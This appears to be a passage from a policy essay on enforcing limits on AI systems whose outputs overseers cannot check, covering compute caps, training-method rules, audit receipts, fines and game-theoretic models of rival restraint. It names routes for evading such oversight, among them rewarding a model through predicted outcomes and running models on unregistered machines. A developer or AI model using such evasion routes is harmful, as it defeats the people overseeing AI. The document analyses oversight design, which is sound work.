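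Inspectors would have to look for something easier to observe. They could limit the computing power used in training, since large data centers are hard to hide. But that limit would also block large systems whose answers people can check, such as those that write computer-checked proofs, and it would weaken over time. If the computing power needed for a given ability fell by two-thirds each year, a developer could reach that ability after five years with less than half a percent of the original amount. Catalini and colleagues make the same objection to export controls on computing power, which they think have gained time but cannot last.

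A more precise rule would cover training methods, for example by forbidding developers from rewarding a model for results that arrive months after its decision. Inspectors would need access to the training code and records, and the expertise to understand them. A developer could also comply on paper by using a second model to predict the later results and rewarding each step immediately based on those predictions, which still amounts to rewarding outcomes.

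Governments could instead license particular AI systems and require a record of every use. Catalini and colleagues recommend cryptographic receipts, records that a company can't later alter undetected. A receipt can prove which version of a model ran, which tools it used and who approved its action. An inspector could then catch a company that ran an unlicensed model in a registered data center. But the receipt doesn't show whether there was a good reason for the approved action, and a company that uses an unregistered computer produces no receipt.

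A fund's results could also suggest that it uses signals no one can check. If checkable signals let traders predict correctly 60% of the time, a fund that is right 70% of the time looks suspicious. An auditor would need about 200 predictions to detect that difference nine times out of ten while wrongly suspecting only one honest fund in twenty. For a fund that is right 61% of the time, the auditor would need about 20,000. Even if the auditor detects a difference, the fund might just employ better analysts.

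Penalties have to be large when detection is slow. If breaking a rule earns a company an extra €100 million a year and inspectors catch it one year in five, the fine must exceed €500 million to make breaking the rule unprofitable. The AI Act caps fines for violating its rules on high-risk systems at €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, the cap is €300 million.

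### Whether rivals would keep an agreement

The first argument for coordination is that a company that deploys an AI system it can't control may lose everything along with its rivals, whereas a country that cheats on a fishing agreement gets more fish.

Suppose two rival companies share a market worth 100, and each gets 50 if neither deploys an uncheckable system. If only one deploys such a system, it gets 80 and the other gets 20, unless a disaster leaves both with nothing. The company that deploys it has an expected payoff of 80(1 − *r*), where *r* is the chance of disaster. That is more than 50 only if *r* is below 37.5%.

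Companies that put the risk at 10% will therefore break the agreement, since 72 is more than 50. At a risk of 50%, a company does better to keep the agreement as long as its rival does. If it expects the rival to break it, it does better to break it too, because joining in would bring 12.5 on average and staying out would bring 10, assuming each system causes a disaster independently. Mutual restraint and mutual racing are therefore both stable at this level of risk, and inspections help because they let each company confirm that the other is still keeping the agreement.

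Much therefore depends on whether the companies agree about the danger. In September 2026, Altman and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, joined other industry leaders in publicly calling for slower development and stronger safety measures, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns* (2026). OpenAI has also promised to support international standards for "when and how development should slow or stop". But the companies have to estimate the risk from systems they can't fully check, so they could sincerely disagree about whether *r* is 1% or 50%.

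Catalini and colleagues make the case that rivalry defeats restraint. They describe a country's security as

own capability − ψ × rival's capability

where ψ measures the intensity of the rivalry. If safety work slows the growth of capability, a country that pauses loses ground, so both sides do as little safety work as they can.

The economists' formula has no term for disaster, so a country always does better by becoming more capable, whatever the value of ψ, and a race follows. They justify the omission by arguing that governments treat defeat by a rival as an immediate danger and misalignment as a distant one. That may describe how governments think today, but a serious accident could change their minds.

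The paper calls slowing automation "a futile goal" and holds that governments can't credibly limit what AI systems are able to do. Murray reports a narrower doubt from Catalini, who thinks companies are under so much pressure to deploy AI that limits allowing it only to assist human workers will fail. A ban on some uncheckable systems might meet less resistance, because companies could still automate a great deal of work, but it would meet more if the banned systems were the most profitable.

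Catalini and colleagues propose that democracies admit only AI services that meet verifiable safety standards, instead of a worldwide limit. Suppose these countries make up 60% of the world market and an uncheckable service earns 30% more than a checked one. A company that sells the uncheckable service only outside these countries would earn 0.4 × 1.3 = 52% of what it could earn by selling the checked service everywhere, so it would do better to meet the standards.

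But the company could sell the checked service inside the group and the uncheckable one outside, and earn 112%. To prevent this, the group would have to exclude any company that sells uncheckable services anywhere. Even that rule wouldn't affect a fund that uses such a system for its own trading, or a government that wants one for its military, because neither needs to sell the service. Members of the group would also be tempted to weaken the standards for their own companies, so the proposal still relies on the kind of cooperation that the paper casts doubt on in other cases.

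A ban would have to last until overseers could evaluate the knowledge it covered, through better elicitation, amplification or some method not yet invented. Nobody knows how long that would take. An agreement with a 10% chance of collapsing each year has a 59% chance of lasting five years, a 35% chance of lasting ten and a 12% chance of lasting twenty. The temptation to leave would probably grow, because each advance in AI would add to the knowledge that nobody was allowed to use. An agreement that let companies use each kind of knowledge once overseers could check it would be easier to keep than one that banned all of it until the whole problem was solved.
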